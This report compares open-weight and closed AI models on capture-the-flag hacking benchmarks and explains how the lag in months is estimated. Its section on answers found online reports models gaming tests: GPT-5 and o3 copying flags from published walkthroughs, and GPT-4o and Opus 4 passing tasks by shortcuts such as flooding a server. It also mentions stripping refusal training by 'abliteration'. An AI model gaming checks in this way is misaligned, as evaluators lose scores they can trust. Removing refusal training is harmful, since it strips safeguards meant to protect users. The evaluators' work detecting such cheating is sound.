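# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models on capture-the-flag hacking tests

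## What the tests measure and how a lag in months is calculated

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are hacking puzzles. The solver exploits a weakness in a program, a website or a cipher to find a short string of text, called the flag, which proves that the attack worked. Students and security professionals have long competed at these challenges. In recent years, government institutes and university groups have also used them to measure how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can hack.

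An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, or weights, are available. Examples include Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss from the US, and Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM from China. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT models, runs only on its developer's service or on approved cloud services. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking skill since 2023 and has found closed models ahead throughout. The size of their lead is harder to determine, and evaluators usually express it in months.

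### What changes once the weights are public

People use a closed model through its developer, who can monitor what they ask, run classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block dangerous requests), ban accounts, repair broken safeguards, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these controls, because nobody can monitor or recall copies on private machines.

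Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and models released with open weights initially keep that training. But anyone who has the weights can often undo it with little effort, for instance by "abliteration", which removes the refusal behaviour from the model. AISI also describes benefits of open weights, which let users keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no company can change or switch off.

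This difference affects the testing too. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own servers, and reached the closed models through cloud services. For the skill tests, it used versions of the closed models without the outer layer of safeguards, so that the scores would reflect what the models could do and not what the public service would block. Each model kept its own refusal training, so any of them could still lose a point by refusing.

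### How an AI agent attempts a challenge

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle as three steps. First, the model reads the task and a record of its recent commands and their results, and writes a new command. Second, the scaffold runs that command on a computer with security tools installed. Third, the scaffold adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit.

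A toy example shows the cycle. The task description is "The file note.txt contains a flag. Find it." The model first writes a command that lists the files in the folder, and the scaffold returns one name, note.txt. The model then opens the file, which contains the line synt{uryyb_jbeyq}. The curly brackets look right for a flag but the letters make no sense, so the model tries shifting each letter along the alphabet. A shift of one place produces more nonsense, but a shift of thirteen produces flag{hello_world}, which the model submits. A program compares the submission with the stored answer and records a 1. Any other string would have scored 0, even if the model's reasoning had been nearly right.

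Real challenges use a working system instead of the scrambled note. In one task that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model receives the source code of a website with a two-stage login. It has to find a username and password in the code, find a programming error that lets a visitor skip the one-time passcode, and use both against a live copy of the site. The files in the model's folder contain only a dummy flag, so the model can't solve the task just by reading them.

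Three settings of such a test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. The first is the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its standard comparison. CAISI's budget for its main CTF set is on a different scale, because it allows 1 million "weighted" tokens. CAISI counts what the model writes in full, distinct text that it reads at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, at a further 2%. A model that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 1 million were distinct, would use 830,000 weighted tokens.

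A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how the evaluator counts them. A model that solves a given task 30% of the time will average about 30% over five attempts, but it has an 83% chance of solving the task at least once. AISI reports averages. Zhang and colleagues used the best of three attempts in part of their work, which raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 12.5% to 17.5%.

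The scaffold can also change how two models rank. In the same study, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 17.5% with one scaffold and three attempts. With another scaffold, which gave the model fuller control of the terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. That gap is small, four of the 40 tasks, but large enough to change an estimate of which model trails the other.

### The five main test suites

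Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University built Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Solving times for the fastest human team on each task range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The test's age is now a weakness because newer models may have been trained on the full write-ups that organisers published for many of the challenges.

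CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's set of 285 difficult CTF challenges, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. CAISI drew the challenges from pwn.college, a teaching platform at Arizona State University. Competitions usually last a day or two and their servers then shut down, so Gupta, Gabani and colleagues set out to preserve old challenges in working order (*CTF Archive*, 2025). Here too, models may have seen the challenges in training, because the archive is public and open source.

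AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or breaking into a website. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. AISI calls this four-level suite its CTF suite in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so its results belong with those of the other CTF tests. Expert scores need some care because each task at that level is worth 12.5 percentage points.

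Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack through many linked steps. This report does not count them as CTF tests, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) also puts them in a separate category from CTF competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI began with adapted public CTF challenges and moved towards ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to steal data from a protected database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped under 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and it gives the models up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defends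 the network, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed each flaw. The model then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can. The grading covers 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. Lee and Brumley call these capabilities "flags", but they are not hidden strings, and ExploitBench is not a CTF test. CAISI reports the share of all available capabilities that a model demonstrated, so a score of 40% does not mean that the model fully exploited 40% of the flaws.

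### Score gap, release-date lag and time to match

The frontier is the best performance reached by any model released up to a given date. Closed and open-weight models have separate frontiers, which form two rising lines on a chart of score against time. The *score gap* is the vertical distance between the lines, or the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on the same date. The *release-date lag* is the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that performed as well. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* shows this lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. *Time to match* is the time from a particular closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that equals it.

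An invented example shows how the three measures differ. Suppose the best closed model scores 20% on a CTF set in January, a better one scores 40% in July, and a third scores 60% the following January. An open-weight model released that same month scores 40%. The score gap is 20 points (60 minus 40). The release-date lag is six months, because a closed model first reached 40% in July. If no earlier open-weight model had reached 40%, the July model's time to match is also six months. The 60% model's time to match is not yet known, because no open-weight model has reached that score.

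The score gap and the lag are connected through the speed of the closed frontier:

release-date lag ≈ score gap ÷ frontier's gain per month

In the example, the frontier gained 20 points in six months, or about 3.3 points a month, so a 20-point gap equals a lag of six months (20 ÷ 3.3). The same gap would have meant a lag of three months if closed models had climbed from 40% to 60% in three months, and twelve months if the climb had taken a year. The lag can therefore shrink while the score gap stays the same or even grows, if closed models' progress is speeding up.

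The same gap in skill now equals a shorter lag in months because the best models are improving faster. AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. Its estimate of how long that length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An open-weight model that could complete tasks only half as long as the best closed model could would be one doubling behind, which is a lag of eight months at the older pace and 4.7 months at the newer one.

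Dividing the score gap by the monthly gain gives an exact lag only if the gain is measured over the range of scores that the open-weight model still has to make up. Using the gain from another period can be badly misleading. On its index of general AI capability, which is not a hacking test, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. That implies the frontier gained two points a month. But Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released eight and a half months apart. At that slower pace, 8 points would be a lag of about eight months. Comparing release dates directly is safer where the scores allow it.

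### Why a lag often has only an upper and a lower bound

In the invented example, the open-weight model exactly matched the July closed model's score of 40%. Suppose it had scored 45% instead, between the July model's 40% and the January closed model's 60%. Under a strict reading of the definition, the lag would be zero, because the first closed model to score at least 45% came out in the same month as the open-weight model, even though it scored 15 points higher. It is more sensible to say that the lag is between zero and six months, since closed developers passed 45% at some point between July and January. An evaluator who wants one number can draw a straight line between the two closed models' scores. The line reaches 45% in mid-August, which gives a lag of about four and a half months, although no closed model with that score was released then.

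Actual releases leave similar gaps between scores. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by between five and eight and a half months, and that whole range is above the four-month average for the period. Uncertainty in the scores makes the lag even harder to determine, because Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

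Evaluators calculate the lag in different ways. AISI finds the closed model whose results are most similar to the open model's and counts from its release date. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted trend lines to ability estimates from item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from school testing. Epoch AI sometimes publishes a range. Its *Open-weight models*, for example, gives one hacking lag as six to seven months.

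A separate problem is that once the best closed models solve nearly everything in a suite, their further progress no longer shows in the scores, and the gap can only narrow. AISI's narrow tasks are near that point. Even under the 2.5-million-token limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that people in the security industry have the same complaint about staged hacking challenges. A score of 95% on such a suite would not show whether an open-weight model was level with the best closed models or far behind them.

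### Why today's lag does not forecast the next match

A lag in months is the present score gap divided by the speed at which closed models improved in the past. The time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model depends on how fast they improve in the future, so a six-month lag does not mean they will match it in six months. In the invented example, open-weight models need another 20 points to reach 60%. This would take six months if they gain 3.3 points a month, and a year if they gain half as much. The January scores do not show how fast they will improve.

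In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models by some of the widest margins AISI had recorded. AISI compared open-weight models released that spring and summer with closed models from before this jump. The resulting lag reflects how long open-weight models took to match earlier advances, which were easier to match. AISI warned that it does not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump.

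The times open-weight models took to match earlier closed models are a better guide because they measure the right thing, but a simple average of them will tend to be too short. It can include only closed models that have already been matched, so it leaves out those that are proving hard to match. A closed model may also improve after its release date. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, so an open-weight model that only matched the first would still have trailed the second.

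Lags have varied widely. Epoch AI compared countries instead of open and closed models and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its general index by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

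## Llama, Mixtral and Qwen on public CTF sets

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran three open-weight models on their 40 Cybench tasks: Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral. (70B and 405B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) They compared these with five closed models, using the same scaffold for all eight. Every model except o1-preview, which could write more, was limited to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per round.

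Each model had one attempt per task in each of two modes. In unguided mode, it received only the task description and files, and had at most 15 rounds, or 120,000 tokens, about a twentieth of AISI's standard limit. In subtask-guided mode, it answered a series of smaller questions, such as which file contains the account credentials. The last question asked for the flag, and the model had at most five rounds per question. In both modes, the solve rate counts only whether the model found the flag.

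| Model | Weights | Version date | Unguided | Subtask-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 20 June 2024 | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 15.0% (6) |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 13 May 2024 | 12.5% (5) | 17.5% (7) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 29 February 2024 | 10.0% (4) | 12.5% (5) |
| o1-preview | Closed | 12 September 2024 | 10.0% (4) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 23 July 2024 | 7.5% (3) | 15.0% (6) |
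| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | April 2024 | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | May 2024 | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 18 April 2024 | 5.0% (2) | 7.5% (3) |

Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral solved the same three tasks without guidance. Claude 3 Opus solved those three and a cryptography puzzle that took the fastest human team 11 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B also solved that puzzle when given the smaller questions. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, so the whole comparison depends on a few easy tasks.

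### What a difference of one to four tasks is worth

In unguided mode, Llama 3.1 405B scored below Claude 3 Opus, which was released 4.8 months earlier, so its lag was at least that long. The study left out GPT-4 from 2023, so Claude 3 Opus was the oldest closed model tested and there is no upper bound. In guided mode, Llama 3.1 405B solved six tasks, between five for Claude 3 Opus and seven for GPT-4o, which implies a lag of between 2.3 and 4.8 months. For Mixtral and Llama 3 70B, both modes give only a lower bound of about seven weeks, the time between the release of Claude 3 Opus and their own.

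By a rough estimate, Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by six months. The best unguided score rose from four tasks to seven between the end of February and 20 June 2024, or about one task every five weeks. At that pace, a closed model would have matched Llama's three tasks in late January. But this estimate extends the trend back to before the oldest model tested, and one task more or less would change it by five weeks.

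Chance can easily explain a gap of one or two tasks. GPT-4o solved two more tasks when it had three attempts, so its result on at least two tasks varied between attempts. The open-weight models had only one attempt. Even the four-task gap between Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence. Claude solved every task that Llama did, plus four more. If the models were equally good and each of those four tasks were a coin toss, one model would still win all four about one time in eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training data ran to April 2024 and could have included published solutions. A one-task gap is therefore almost no evidence about the lag, and a four-task gap suggests a lag of several months but is too weak to give a number.

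The choice of test setup could matter more than any of these gaps. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard later tested models on the 40 tasks collected by Zhang and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B solved none of them, while o1-preview solved eight, twice as many as in the original study. The best closed model, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, solved ten. The score gap is much wider on the leaderboard, but it gives a weaker bound on the lag. The oldest closed model listed, GPT-4o mini, solved three tasks, and its version date is only five days before Llama 3.1's release. The leaderboard therefore shows only that Llama 3.1 405B trailed by at least five days.

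### What Meta reported about Llama

Meta tested the offensive skill of its own models with a series of benchmarks called CyberSecEval. The April 2024 version, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), added four sets of tests in exploiting software flaws. The models tested included Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 and a Mistral model. In these tests, models with coding ability did better than those without, but none was yet proficient at writing exploits.

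Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 did not outperform common tools that use no language model on tests it describes as capture-the-flag challenges. Meta gave no CTF score with that statement, and a comparison with conventional tools can't show how far Llama trailed closed models.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), released the same day as Llama 3.1, also added a test to the series of whether Llama could carry out an attack by itself. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis that reviews the test, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B each controlled a terminal with hacking tools and tried to take over a machine on an isolated network, one command at a time. This was a cyber range test, not a CTF. The thesis also describes an earlier range study, AutoAttacker, in which GPT-4 could orchestrate attacks but GPT-3.5 and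 two Llama 2 models could not. Llama 2 came out four months after GPT-4, so it trailed GPT-4 by at least four months.

Llama 4, from April 2025, appears neither on the Princeton leaderboard nor in the CAIBench results below.

### Ten models on NYU CTF Bench

A larger set of tasks reduces the effect of chance. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, a competition organised by students at New York University. Zhang and colleagues class CSAW as university-level, below the professional competitions that Cybench draws on.

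Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, ran ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges. They extended an existing scaffold, D-CIPHER, which splits the work between a planner and executors. Replacing ordinary Ubuntu Linux with Kali Linux, a security-testing operating system, with more than 100 hacking tools installed, raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. Adding tips for each type of challenge often lowered the solve rate when the models already had good tools.

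In Wizwand's *Capture The Flag on NYU CTF Bench full 200-challenge*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 118 challenges solved (59%), followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 104 (52%). The other eight results were 54, 39, 36, 27, 13, 8, 7 and 5. The third-placed model spent five cents per solved challenge, the figure Merves and colleagues give for Gemini 3 Flash, so closed models took the top three places. Any open-weight model in the study therefore solved at most 39 challenges (19.5%), at least 39.5 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

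This gap is far too wide to be chance, but it does not give the lag in months. The three leaders came out between 18 November and 17 December 2025, according to dates listed by the software company Quesma. Closed models had therefore passed 19.5% by mid-November, but they may have done so earlier. An open-weight model released in mid-February 2026 would have trailed by at least three months. For one released before 18 November 2025, the three leaders' release dates give no minimum lag.

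The lowest scores probably reflect difficulty using the test setup as well as a lack of hacking skill. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges in the original NYU study of 2024. Three of the ten models that Merves and colleagues tested two years later solved fewer, despite a better-equipped scaffold. Merves and colleagues caution that the scores depend partly on how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and its provider's interface. A model that formats its commands wrongly can fail a challenge it could otherwise solve.

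As with Cybench, the models may have seen solutions to these older challenges in training. *CTFusion* (2026) tested three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on NYU CTF Bench and on five live competitions. They solved an average of 12.6% of the NYU challenges and 5.3% of the live ones with the D-CIPHER scaffold, and 16.3% and 7.2% with the EnIGMA scaffold. The live challenges may have been harder, but either way a score on the old set is a poor guide to performance on new challenges. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old set may still be useful for comparing models. Because all three were closed, the study can't show whether old challenges inflate the scores of open-weight models more or less than those of closed ones.

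### Qwen3-32B in CAIBench

The clearest public comparison for Qwen is CAIBench, from October 2025. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and three closed models with the same simple agent on Base, a set of 23 mostly easy CTF challenges, and on a selection of Cybench tasks. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a security company that also entered two of its own models, which the table omits.

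| Model | Weights | Release | Base | Cybench selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | September 2025 | 75% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 58% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | March 2025 (preview), June 2025 (final) | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | April 2025 | 45% | 10% |

Qwen came last on both sets. It was not far behind on Base, where the solving times show that it completed 11 challenges and GPT-5 completed the same 11 plus three others. The models' results differed more on the harder Cybench tasks, where Qwen solved 10% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. The paper gives the size of its Cybench selection as 35 tasks in one place and 38 in another, so Qwen solved three or four tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16 or 17.

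Qwen3-32B did much better on written questions about security. It scored 88% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, against 87% for GPT-5, and it also led by one point on SecEval, another multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-R1, the other open-weight model in the study, matched Qwen's 88% on CyberMetric, but Sanz-Gómez and colleagues published no CTF score for it. The gap between open-weight and closed models appeared when they had to use their knowledge over many steps, not in these quiz scores.

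Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only closed model in the study that may have come out before Qwen3-32B. If its March preview counts as the release, Qwen trailed by at least a month. If only the final June version counts, every closed model in the study was newer than Qwen, and the results set no lower bound on the lag. They set no upper bound in either case, because the study included no older closed model that Qwen could have matched.

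Equal Cybench scores from different setups do not show equal skill. For example, o1-preview scored 10% in the 2024 Cybench study and 20% on the Princeton leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus's 10% in the 2024 study therefore does not show that it was as capable as Qwen3-32B, which got the same score 14 months of releases later. CAIBench's setup also appears to have produced low scores. It reported 46% for its best model in October 2025, while Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top Cybench score at 82% by November. Newer models account for some of the difference, but probably not all.

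Converting the score gap into months gives no firmer estimate of the lag, because the result depends on which period's rate of progress is used. Qwen trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 36 points on the Cybench selection. Between GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, the best closed score in the study rose by 18 points in less than two months. At that pace, 36 points is about three and a half months of progress. At the pace of early 2024, when the best score in the original Cybench study rose by two points a month, it would be a year and a half. Irregular found a similar acceleration across the industry. Most models stayed below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025. Qwen3-32B came out before that rise, and the closed models that led CAIBench came out during it.

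The 36-point gap also overstates how far open-weight models in general had fallen behind. Qwen3-32B is fairly small, and CAIBench did not test the much larger open-weight Qwen3 that Alibaba released at the same time. The results also don't cover versions of Qwen3-32B that others could train further. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that extra training on CTF tasks can improve such scores.

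Government evaluators have published little that shows more precisely how far Qwen trails closed models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its July 2026 comparison as the open-weight models most likely to lead, and it gave no result for any Qwen model. It also reported that unnamed open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. Qwen3-32B came out in that period. If AISI's range describes the strongest open-weight models of the time, a model of Qwen3-32B's size probably trailed by at least as much.

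## CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI, a US government body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and one of Kimi K2 Thinking in December. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so the September evaluation compared Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. However, one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has open weights, so the results also show how an American open-weight model compared with the DeepSeek models and the closed American models.

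The hacking results come from Cybench, the public set of 40 CTF tasks, and CVE-Bench, which tests exploit-writing and is not a CTF test. In CVE-Bench, a model must exploit a known software flaw to cause a specific effect on a server, such as creating a file. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of such flaws. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the public version of CVE-Bench as covering 40 critical flaws in web applications. CAISI uses a private version that combines some of those tasks with private ones and has 15 tasks in the logs that CAISI later reviewed.

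| Model | Developer | Weights | Release in 2025 | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 20 January | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | Closed | 22 May | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Open | 28 May | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open | 5 August | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 7 August | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 21 August | 40.0% | 36.7% |
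| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Open | 6 November | 40.0% | 50.5% |

CAISI published these scores together in December, but it appears to have run new tests only on Kimi K2 Thinking, because the Cybench scores for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 match the rounded figures from its September evaluation. TechRepublic reported those figures in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

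### Attempts, budgets and the effect of the setup

CAISI must have averaged several attempts at each task, because a single attempt at each of Cybench's 40 tasks can only produce a multiple of 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. If every task got the same number of attempts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss each had at least five per task, Opus 4 at least four and R1 at least three. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky attempt, but the tests are so small that one task still counts for 2.5 percentage points on Cybench and 6.7 on CVE-Bench.

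CAISI ran the models in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and described its weighted-token measure in an appendix to the DeepSeek evaluation. The exact budget probably mattered less than it would today. UK AISI found that, until November 2025, a larger budget rarely improved results on hacking tasks, because many models lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger well.

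Other parts of the setup can change a score a great deal. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, gives results for four open-weight models on the same 40 tasks. The larger gpt-oss model solved only 11 of them (27.5%), even though a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. CAISI's average of 49.5% is equivalent to almost 20 tasks.

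That difference is about as large as the gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5 in CAISI's own results, so it is safer to compare models within those results. CAISI said in 2026 that it controls token budgets and scaffolds across its tests to keep scores comparable. The 2025 scores affect later estimates because CAISI still includes Cybench and CVE-Bench results when it calculates lags.

### How far DeepSeek and Kimi trailed

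Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Opus 4 on both tests, although it came out five and a half months later. If the differences in score are real, it lagged by at least that long. The differences are about three tasks on Cybench and between two and three on CVE-Bench, so chance could explain either one alone but is less likely to explain both. A lag of at least three months is much more certain, because Kimi also trailed GPT-5, which was released in early August, by 33.5 points on Cybench, or about 13 tasks.

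DeepSeek V3.1 came out three months after Opus 4 and scored lower on both tests, so it trailed by at least three months. R1-0528 came out six days after Opus 4, so its scores show a lag of at least six days. R1 came out before both closed models, so its scores set no minimum lag.

The table sets no upper bound on any of these figures, because no closed model in it scored as low as the Chinese models. Estimating them roughly requires an assumption about how fast closed models were improving before Opus 4. Between Opus 4 and GPT-5, the best Cybench score in the table rose by 26.6 points in two and a half months. At that pace, a closed model would have reached 40% about three weeks before Opus 4, making Kimi's lag a little over six months and V3.1's just under four. At the early-2024 pace of two points a month, Kimi's lag would be nine months and V3.1's about six and a half. The faster pace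 comes from only two models by different companies, and the slower one from a different test setup. The same calculation is impossible for CVE-Bench, because GPT-5 scored slightly below Opus 4 and the best score did not rise.

A separate test of general skill suggests a similar lag. METR, a research group that measures how long a software task AI models can complete, found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. That implies a lag of five to ten months. METR's tasks were not CTF challenges, so this supports the estimate only indirectly.

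On Cybench, the Chinese models' progress slowed while closed models improved rapidly. DeepSeek's score rose from 16.7% in January to 35.5% in May, but V3.1 added only 4.5 points and Kimi added none. The gap between the best Chinese model and the best closed model in the table grew from 11.4 points at the end of May to 33.5 in August. On CVE-Bench, however, the gap stayed at about 30 points through the summer, and Kimi then reduced it to 16.2. The real gaps in November may have been larger on both tests, because CAISI's table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had clearly beaten GPT-5 in CAIBench.

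CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, which fits that description. Kimi scored 13.8 points higher on CVE-Bench, which fits less well, but the test is so small that the difference equals only about two tasks.

### What gpt-oss shows about open-weight models

On Cybench, the best open-weight model in August 2025 was the American gpt-oss, which scored 9.5 points above DeepSeek V3.1, released 16 days later. It also scored 2.6 points above Opus 4, a difference of about one task, so the two were effectively level. An open-weight model had therefore matched Opus 4 within two and a half months of its release, while Kimi K2 Thinking, released five and a half months after Opus 4, still scored below it. Using only Chinese models to estimate how far open-weight models trail would overstate the lag on this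 test by at least three months.

If Opus 4 was the best closed model before August, gpt-oss trailed by at most two and a half months. Linear interpolation between the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 gives a lag of about 2.2 months for gpt-oss.

But Opus 4 may not have been the best closed model on Cybench in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April, and CAISI also ran it on Cybench, though neither evaluation includes o3's score. If o3 scored 49.5% or more, gpt-oss trailed by at least 3.6 months rather than at most 2.5, and Kimi by at least 6.7 months.

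gpt-oss compared less well on CVE-Bench, where it scored 24.5 points below Opus 4 and so trailed by at least two and a half months. No open-weight model in the table had matched Opus 4 on this test by November, but Kimi came closest, scoring 8.3 points above gpt-oss. By the end of the year, the leading open-weight model in CAISI's results was therefore American on one test and Chinese on the other. All the gpt-oss scores are for the model OpenAI published, not the version it gave extra hacking training for its own risk tests.

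### Answers that models found online

In November 2025, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman reported that some models had solved test tasks in ways the evaluators had not intended. They had searched CAISI's stored logs with an AI tool described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI reviewers received the record of each attempt, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases with an average score of at least 5. People then checked every successful case, although the tool may have missed some.

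CAISI found that GPT-5 got the answer to a Cybench task from the internet three times and o3 did so once. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the flag, and submitted what it found. The instructions had not forbidden this, but CAISI has since added a rule against it, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI also now limits internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

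These cases could have raised GPT-5's score only slightly. If it made five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, three of those 200 attempts are worth 1.5 points, and its score without them would be 72%. If GPT-5 instead looked up the answer on every attempt at three tasks, removing credit for all three would lower its score by 7.5 points to 66%, still 16.5 points ahead of gpt-oss and 26 ahead of Kimi. That correction may be too large, because GPT-5 might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the answers. GPT-5 would fall to Opus 4's level only if online answers accounted for about 11 of the 40 tasks.

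The Cybench lower bound on Kimi's lag depends on Opus 4, not GPT-5, and the review found no case in which Opus 4 solved a Cybench task with an answer from the internet. The review also found no such cases for R1 and R1-0528, but its list of models does not include V3.1, gpt-oss or Kimi K2 Thinking. If any of those three looked up answers, the true gap would be wider than the scores indicate.

Unintended solutions were more common on CVE-Bench, where they accounted for at least 4.8% of all attempts in the logs, compared with 0.3% on Cybench. The CVE-Bench grading program checked only whether the required effect had occurred on the server, not how the model had caused it. In one task, which required making a server unresponsive, GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data instead of using the intended flaw. Opus 4 also used such shortcuts.

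If Opus 4 used shortcuts at the average rate, removing them would lower its score by about five points and leave it 11 points ahead of Kimi. But several models found shortcuts in the same few tasks. If Opus 4 solved three tasks only by using shortcuts, removing those tasks from its score would lower it to 46.7%, below Kimi's 50.5%, and CVE-Bench would no longer show that Kimi trailed by five and a half months. CAISI does not name GPT-5 among the models that used these shortcuts, so the three-month lower bound is also less likely to be affected by this problem.

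The bias may well favour closed models overall. CAISI's *Background* to the review cites a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Cheating can therefore raise the scores of the leading models most.

### The political framing and the critics

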